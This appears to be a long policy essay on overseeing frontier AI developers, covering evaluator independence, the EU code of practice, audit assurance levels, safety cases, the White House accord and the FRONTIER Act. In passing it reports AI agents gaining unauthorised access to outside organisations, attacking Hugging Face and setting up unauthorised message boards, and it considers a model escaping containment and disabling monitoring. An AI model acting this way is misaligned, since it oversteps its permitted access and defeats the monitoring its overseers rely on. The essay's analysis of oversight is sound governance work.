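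Government money makes evaluators independent of the companies but dependent on politicians, who may want AI to grow quickly and can cut a budget after an awkward report. METR already receives some public money, from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. Public funding also doesn't guarantee access to models. ITPro reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

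If a regulator assigned evaluators, developers could no longer choose their own. This is the closest of these remedies to what worked in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would instead have the government license independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the bill, warns that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". That danger is real, but a licence alone won't remove it. Gujarat's auditors had to be certified under the ordinary system too.

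Random assignment would also be awkward in AI. Evaluators such as SecureBio and Goodfire are specialists, so a lottery could easily pick one with the wrong expertise. They also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where starting with a new client is costly. A regulator might pick at random from a short list of qualified teams and keep the same team in place for two or three years.

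Re-checks are harder to copy. If each reading in Gujarat had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who faked ten would have had an 89% chance of someone repeating at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An embedded evaluator may publish only two reports on a company in a year, and the same odds would give a 36% chance of anyone repeating either, so AI evaluations would need re-checks much more often. A second team can rerun a capability test fairly easily, but it is harder to repeat a judgment about whether training encouraged deception, and there is no agreed true value to compare the answer with. Without one, it is also hard to pay evaluators for accuracy.

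Cooling-off rules might stop an evaluator from joining a company within a year or two of assessing it, or stop a former employee from assessing the company too soon after leaving. An evaluator who can't soon take a job at the company has less reason to go easy on it. But these rules don't affect friendships, donors or the company's choice of evaluator, and they shrink an already small pool of candidates.

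### Too few evaluators

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reports. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight people to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

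Money alone won't solve this soon. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including computing, METR's $71 million in new commitments would pay for about 140 people for a year, roughly three times its present staff, but these people are hard to find. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers, and that the FRONTIER Act would help build a separate profession by creating a market for verification. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, says METR competes directly with the leading developers for staff.

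Strict independence rules worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators, because the people who best understand how frontier models are trained have often worked for a company that trains them, and know people who still do. A sensible compromise would let former employees explain a company's systems to the evaluation team but have someone else judge the company.

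## Common safety standards: the EU code, company frameworks and levels of audit

Even a fully independent evaluator needs a standard to check a company against. People in AI use the word "standard" for four different things. Suppose a company has trained a model that may be able to hack into other people's computers.

- A process standard sets out the steps the company must take, such as assessing the model's hacking ability before release.
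- A measurement standard fixes how to assess it: which tasks, how many attempts, which tools, and which safeguards to switch off.
- An acceptance standard fixes which results are bad enough that the company may not go ahead.
- An audit standard fixes who checks the company's work, what they can see and how sure they have to be.

A company could follow every step of a demanding process, use an easy test and then meet a limit it had set for itself. Amodei's plan for common standards among developers in democratic countries would need all four kinds of standard. Process standards are the most developed, largely because of the European Union, while work on acceptance standards has barely begun.

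### Who signed the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly the large-scale harms that come with frontier capabilities. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

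*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers. Companies that don't sign still have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that even following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

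### The steps in the safety chapter

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets out a cycle that a company must complete at least once before putting a model on the EU market:

1. Write a safety framework. It describes the company's risk tiers, the safeguards each tier calls for and who is responsible for what. It also estimates when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far.
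2. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that understate what the model can do.
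5. If they are not acceptable, add safeguards and go through the analysis again.
6. Send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the day the model goes on the market. For a company's most capable models, an update is due at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Companies also run lighter tests during development, at trigger points they choose, and monitor models after release. They must report serious incidents. They have two days after learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

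Parts of this detailed process standard would be useful for pacing. In its report to the AI Office, a company has to outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including its use of other AI models to do so. A regulator that wanted to slow recursive self-improvement would need this kind of advance notice. Signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, also commit to proceed with development, release and use only if the risks are acceptable. On paper, this requires them to pause training if the risks are unacceptable.

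However, each company decides for itself what risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and mostly based on capability, and at least one must be above the current model's level, but the code sets no numbers for them. Two companies could therefore follow the code correctly and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models, each with a written justification.

### Outside evaluators, with two exceptions

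The code requires a company to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own staff. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, maintain good information security and promise to protect commercial secrets. They should get adequate access, which may include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

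A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is no riskier than an existing model that counts as safe. To show this, the company must find no new way for the model to cause harm, run benchmarks on which it scores at most negligibly higher than the older model, and know of nothing else that would make it more dangerous. This exemption seems reasonable for smaller models and should rarely apply to a new flagship.

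The other exception applies when the company looked early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but couldn't appoint any qualified ones. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. With so few evaluators available, this could become a common excuse, but the code at least requires the company to explain in its report to the AI Office why it didn't appoint any.

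The code gives 20 business days as an adequate time for most evaluations. SecureBio had four to evaluate OpenAI's Astra. This suggests that practice can fall far short of a standard OpenAI has signed, but it does not prove a breach, because the code's figure is an example and other teams may have had longer.

The code is much weaker on audits of the company itself. It requires someone inside the company to provide assurance that risk management is adequate, but requires outside assurance only "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of these duties, identifies the division of responsibilities as the part that most needs clarification.

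### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For model developers, the Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first formal requests for information went out later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models already in use, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries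 of their training data. Some recipients were Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which cautions that a request is not a finding of wrongdoing or a penalty.

In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests covering security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

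The Act regulates models on the EU market, but OpenAI did not plan to release the main model behind the July attack. The code also covers development before release, though this helps most with models intended for customers. If the lawyers who read the Act narrowly are right, the most detailed process standard in force may not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was still questioning the two companies. If their answers are inadequate, the AI Office could next evaluate the models itself. In nearly four months of enforcement, the Commission has usefully pressed for information but has issued no public ruling on what level of risk is acceptable.

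### One risk, three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each write their own acceptance standard in their safety frameworks. The versions in force in late 2025 all had thresholds for automated AI research. The companies revise these frameworks often. For example, Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

| Framework | Threshold for doing research work | Threshold for faster progress |
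|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would; at the higher level, works as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
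| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Progress "substantially" faster than in the past |

If AI progress became three times as fast, it would pass Anthropic's threshold of two but not OpenAI's threshold of five. Google's threshold uses the word "substantially", so it is unclear whether a threefold speedup would meet it. The thresholds are also hard to compare because the companies measure progress differently. Anthropic counted effective computing power, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in algorithms. OpenAI counted the time between generations of models, and it used 2024 alone as its baseline instead of a six-year average.

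METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic doesn't fit any of these thresholds, because it is based on benchmark scores. The thresholds for research work are also hard to compare with one another. A model would probably replace a junior researcher well before it could replace any team at Google, so a report that a company had "crossed its automation threshold" would mean little without the threshold's exact wording.

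Agreeing on one threshold would help only if companies also measured in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a developer reporting some results as "pass@5", where a task counts as solved if any of five attempts works. If a model has a 20% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 score is

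1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Under a common limit of 50%, one company could report 20% for a model and release it, while another could report a figure over the limit for the same model and have to hold it back. OpenAI's proposal to publish perplexity figures would standardise one measurement, but it would not set a limit on how much progress is acceptable.

The frameworks also differed on audits. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found that one framework required regular outside security audits for highly capable models, and that others did not mention internal or external audits.

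### What NIST, ISO and the industry have produced

Established standards bodies have mostly written process standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Both help organisations of every kind identify, measure and manage AI risks, and let each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

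The international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, covering matters such as policies, responsibilities and regular reviews, and a company can get a certificate for meeting it. ISO/IEC 42006, an audit standard from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. A certificate is evidence that the company manages its AI work in an orderly way, but it provides very little evidence about whether a particular model will attack another company.

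Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In 2025 it published technical reports on capability assessments, thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessment. The reports give developers a shared vocabulary and describe good practice, but they do not commit the members to a common threshold.

METR (2025) also wrote a sample safety framework based on the EU code and released it into the public domain, so a new developer can copy a decent process with little effort.

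### How much an audit can establish

Audit standards are less developed, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading audits. The levels indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | What the auditor sees | An example of what it can conclude | What it can miss |
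|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model over an API, with safety filters on or off; limited documents and interviews | No sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, months or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, skilled fraud |
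| AAL-3, years | All models, detailed records of computing use, any process and all relevant staff | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion, compromised chips |
| AAL-4, continuous | Everything above, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The company is keeping agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks did not know about |

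In January 2026 only AAL-1 existed, in early pilots. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The arrangements of 2026 don't match the levels exactly. METR's remote test of GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly AAL-1. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. It goes further in some ways, since nobody has reported an end date, but it cannot see model architecture. Apollo's access to training records at OpenAI also resembles AAL-2, but the restrictions on its talking to staff do not. SecureBio had only four days with Astra, which is too short even for AAL-1. Accenture's work for Anthropic could not qualify for AAL-3, whatever access it had, because that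 level requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor.

For pacing, the most important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. If rivals promised to limit their training runs, each would want to know that the others had no secret ones. An AAL-2 auditor cannot establish this, because it would require a full account of how the company had used its chips, which is technically hard. A shared limit would therefore have to rely on trust at first, or wait for a level of audit that nobody has yet shown to work.

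Money is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The chairs who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. At $1 million each, auditing all of them once at AAL-2 would cost $5 million to $15 million, a small amount compared with what these companies spend on computing.

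AI auditing still lacks much of the institutional support it needs. Brundage and colleagues want accreditation for auditors, a body to oversee them (like the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States) and legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith. They also note that there is no agreement on how much a model can change before its audit expires, which matters a lot when a developer updates its models every few weeks. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who have an interest in more auditing but are also among the few people who have tried it.

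### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a training run or a use of a model is acceptably safe. The method comes from engineering fields where failures can kill people. It is especially useful before a training run, when the developer has no finished model to test and must argue from earlier models, forecasts and containment measures.

Suppose a company wants to train a model on hacking tasks. Its safety case might make three claims:

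1. The model will probably be unable to break out of its test environment, judging by the previous model and the expected improvement.
2. If it does break out, monitoring will catch it before it does damage.
3. Staff will test checkpoints during the run and stop if the model is improving faster than forecast.

The case should give evidence for each claim and list the assumptions behind that claim. If the chance of a breakout is 5% and monitoring misses one breakout in ten, the chance of an undetected breakout is 0.5%, provided the two failures are independent. If whatever lets the model out also disables the monitoring, the chance is 5%. Reviewers should therefore spend a lot of time looking for single mistakes that could defeat several safeguards.

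Such a review could have caught problems in OpenAI's July evaluation. A safety case would have needed evidence that each agent would work alone. A reviewer who heard about the earlier unauthorised message boards would have had good reason to reject that claim before anyone started the agents. The case would also have needed to justify the reduced safeguards.

The EU code asks developers for something similar in their report to the AI Office, which should explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that justification. But the report is normally due when the model reaches the market, long after the main training run. Requiring a safety case before that run would make the pace of development depend on evidence, since training could not start until the argument was good enough.

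Someone still has to decide whether the safety case is good enough. If the developer both writes and approves it, the requirement may produce longer documents without causing any delay. Auditors would verify most or all of the argument at AAL-2, and every important part at AAL-3. Transluce's agreement already lets it read safety case documents at OpenAI, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report showed that an outside reader can find serious weaknesses in such arguments, but neither organisation can stop a run.

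### Would early standards freeze immature practice?

One objection to common safety standards is that the field is too young for them. Once a standard exists, companies build departments and software around it, auditors learn to check it, and regulators become reluctant to change it. Developers may then keep running an outdated test because the rules require it, even though they know of a better one.

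The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The drafting chairs say that the threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cite estimates that it could cover hundreds within a few years. They want the Commission to update it so that the rules stay focused on the most advanced models.

The usual reply is that a rough standard can be revised quickly and gives everyone something to improve. The code provides for some revision. It requires companies to use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and to review their frameworks at least once a year, and it lets them substitute better methods. The chairs also asked for regular reviews of the chapter itself, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

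If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in the two years between reviews. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it grows about elevenfold. A benchmark written into the rules would be useless well before the next review. The term "state of the art" avoids this problem, but it lets a company accused of using a weak test argue that nobody had agreed on a better one.

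The objection is strongest against measurement standards, and METR's shortage of long tasks shows how quickly a good test can stop being useful. It is much weaker against process and audit standards. Rules such as giving evaluators 20 business days, reporting a serious breach within five and letting auditors publish their findings will probably still make sense when the next model arrives. Regulators could set rules like these now and leave the choice of tests to guidance that they update every few months. Acceptance standards are a harder case, but waiting has a drawback there too, because each developer keeps using its own limit until somebody sets a common one.

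## The White House accord and laws that require audits

The United States has no federal law that sets a common limit on risk or requires audits of frontier developers. It has a one-page voluntary accord, several state laws that mostly concern disclosure, and a growing number of proposals for stronger measures.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to:

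1. "Implement" internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. "Empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Partner with (the verb in National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*) an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
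4. "Designate" an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The third commitment is the only one that involves an outsider, and it leaves most of the important terms open. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could later assess them. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord omits these definitions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method.

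The company also decides what its controls are intended to do, so weak controls that work "as intended" would pass. The assessor's report goes to the board committee, with no commitment to publish it.

The White House accord imposes no penalties for violations and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, says the accord is 308 words long and sets no deadlines.

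The Federal Trade Commission might indirectly penalize companies that break the accord. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and advertising compliance while ignoring the accord could count as deception. AI Central reports that the commission is already investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed and contained a series of agent incidents, and that it plans to compel testimony from METR as well.

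In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. AI Central complains that the companies agreed to less than they had publicly demanded that month. Both views are fair, since the accord probably changes little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised more, but puts Google, Meta and xAI on record as accepting outside assessment.

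### State laws on disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

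New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic supported both laws, as well as SB 315 in Illinois.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic wanted disclosure first. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce evidence for better-targeted laws later. By June 2026 he thought that evidence existed and that binding tests should follow.

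thezvi illustrates a weakness of disclosure with Anthropic, which wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one as its real policy. thezvi also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they chose to. How much SB 53 achieves therefore depends on how California carries it out, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

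Two other California bills deal with auditors. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by auditors. SB 813, introduced the same year, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers. Its original version would also have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage.

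### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

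It would create two audits. Under one, a "large" developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. A developer is large if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

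A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models it uses only internally. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the recommended fixes, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that was adequate.

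A developer that promised one day of testing before each release and kept that promise would pass the annual audit, but it ought to fail the verifier's assessment. The accord's third commitment resembles the annual audit because both hold a company to its own plans.

The verifier can judge adequacy against the bill's acceptance standard, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $100 billion. The model would seem to pass if its developer forecasts $200 billion in benefits, and a more useful model could carry an even greater risk and still pass. The standard also gives developers a reason to forecast benefits generously.

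The developer would still choose and pay its auditor and its verifier, just as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors under the system that produced false reports. The bill adds some protections that Gujarat's system lacked. The Commerce Department would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. Congress's watchdog would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry.

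Refusing access or skipping an assessment could cost a developer $1 million a day. That is about $365 million a year, roughly a fifth of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier but less than 1% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Refusing to make a recommended fix is not itself a violation, though the department could write rules requiring some fixes.

The verifiers would also start late. The department would have 180 days to write the rules and would then have to license a verifier, and developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the first licence came a year later, the first report might not arrive until September 2029.

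### Who could block training or release?

The FRONTIER Act would give the power to stop a model to the Commerce Secretary, not to auditors or verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.

The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The developer would have 10 days after a provisional order took effect to request a hearing, and the order would lapse within 45 days unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding each time. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

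These powers are strong but cover a narrow range of situations. The risk has to be "present or impending" and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A training run that might produce a dangerous model in six months would be hard to fit into that definition. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way unless a law expressly allowed it.

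A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, describes the challenge as learning about many events but acting only on large ones. For example, developers would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if it harmed nobody. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have triggered such a report, but it is much less clear whether the attack would have justified a suspension.

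Anthropic's position changed during the year. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside testing found unacceptably risky in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. His November principles would also let the government block training and internal deployment, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article with an unusually full summary. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it.

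| Proposal | Can anyone outside the company stop training? | Can anyone outside the company stop release? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No | None |
| Anthropic's outline, June | Not proposed | The government | Unacceptable risk in four areas |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's principles, November | The government | The government | Unacceptable risk, after a defined process |

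"Unacceptable" is a lower threshold than "imminent catastrophic" and suits pacing much better, because a regulator could act while a problem was still developing. It is also vaguer. In his June outline, Amodei called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That protection would matter more if officials could stop a company's research as well as its products.

The third of his November principles, embedded evaluators, would supply evidence to whoever had the power to call a halt, but would not give anyone that power. thezvi supports testing and auditing but wants Anthropic to explain how they would be enforced.

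Fatima Faisal Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes Amodei's November plan as more detailed and more explicit about limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

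An older Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for refusing at no less than $1 million a day. The bill mainly requires developers to take part in the tests. That would stop them from avoiding examination, but the law would also have to specify what happens when a model does badly.

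### Deadlines that let a model ship untested

A deadline can make compulsory testing more acceptable to companies. If the evaluator has not finished by a certain day, the developer may release the model anyway. This prevents an agency from delaying a release indefinitely, but it also means that a missed deadline counts as approval.

A government office with two teams, each needing 30 days per model, could evaluate only two of five models submitted in the same week before a 45-day deadline. The other three could then go on sale without an evaluation. This is a realistic problem because competitors often release models close together. A developer could also use up the time by handing over documents slowly, and a government that disliked the law could weaken it just by cutting the office's budget.

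Amodei compares frontier AI to drugs, and American drug law once had such a deadline. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. In 1962 Congress replaced the deadline with a requirement that the FDA approve each new drug before it could be sold.

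An AI law could avoid the worst of this by pausing the evaluation deadline whenever a developer owes the evaluator information. It could also keep the model off the market until the evaluation is complete and let the developer go to court if the agency is unreasonably slow. The second rule is safer, but without a well-staffed agency it would delay releases for reasons unrelated to risk.

The FRONTIER Act has no such deadline because it does not require an outside evaluation before release. A verifier that reports every six months may well examine a model only after customers have used it for months.

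### Should federal law displace state law?

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children.

It is not entirely clear whether the bill would affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because "new" could mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes or any that go beyond it. A state could apparently still limit how fast a company develops AI, since that is not one of the three areas, but it could not require an outside auditor to check whether the company complied.

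Supporters want one set of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Democratic Rep. Scott Peters contrasts the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposed a milder exchange that would pair federal disclosure rules with a three-year "learning period" during which states could not pass certain kinds of AI law.

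The June draft of the Great American AI Act offered federal audits in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill is narrower but has no end date.

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. thezvi agrees, and would accept preemption only of the specific things a federal law already covers. The FRONTIER Act's scope is fairly close to that. Permanent preemption is harder to defend, because the rules may quickly become outdated and the states have so far moved faster than Congress. If preemption expired after three years, companies would have uniform rules until then, and Congress would have to revisit them.

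### Does compliance protect a company from lawsuits?

People harmed by an AI model can generally sue under state tort law, which holds people liable for injuries they cause through carelessness. Amodei opposes any weakening of this liability. A company that complies with AI legislation could still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care.

The argument for a legal shield, as in the original SB 813, is that it gives companies a reason to seek certification without requiring it. But once certified, a company has less reason to do anything the certifier didn't think of, which is a serious drawback in a field where tests go out of date within months.

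Liability alone is not enough either, as Amodei and thezvi both argue. If a company worth $1.5 trillion runs the same 1% risk of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss to everyone is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $15 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. A company that responds only to lawsuits will therefore take too much risk. A large enough disaster might also leave no courts to hear the lawsuits.

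The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such protection from lawsuits, but it protects verifiers almost completely. People could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed only if the verifier's wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. They could not sue it for property damage. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules would not be liable.

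Verifiers need some protection from lawsuits, because an evaluator such as METR could not pay for even a small part of a billion-dollar disaster and insurers probably would not cover one. But with near-total immunity, a careless verifier mainly risks losing its licence. Allowing lawsuits for gross negligence, with damages capped at some multiple of the verifier's fee, would preserve more of the incentive to be careful without bankrupting honest evaluators.

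### Do monitors need the threat of penalties?

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the idea of voluntary monitoring. He argues that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it, and that this sort of monitoring doesn't work without government force and the threat of heavy fines. He also expects the companies to capture their evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he thinks an evaluator with the same skills, a desk in the same office and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one.

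He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because federal law already required public companies to have independent audits, and Enron's auditor still failed. Congress then set up a public board to inspect and discipline auditors. A law that only requires developers to hire auditors would repeat the arrangement that failed at Enron, so the federal power to revoke a verifier's licence may be as important as the fines on developers.

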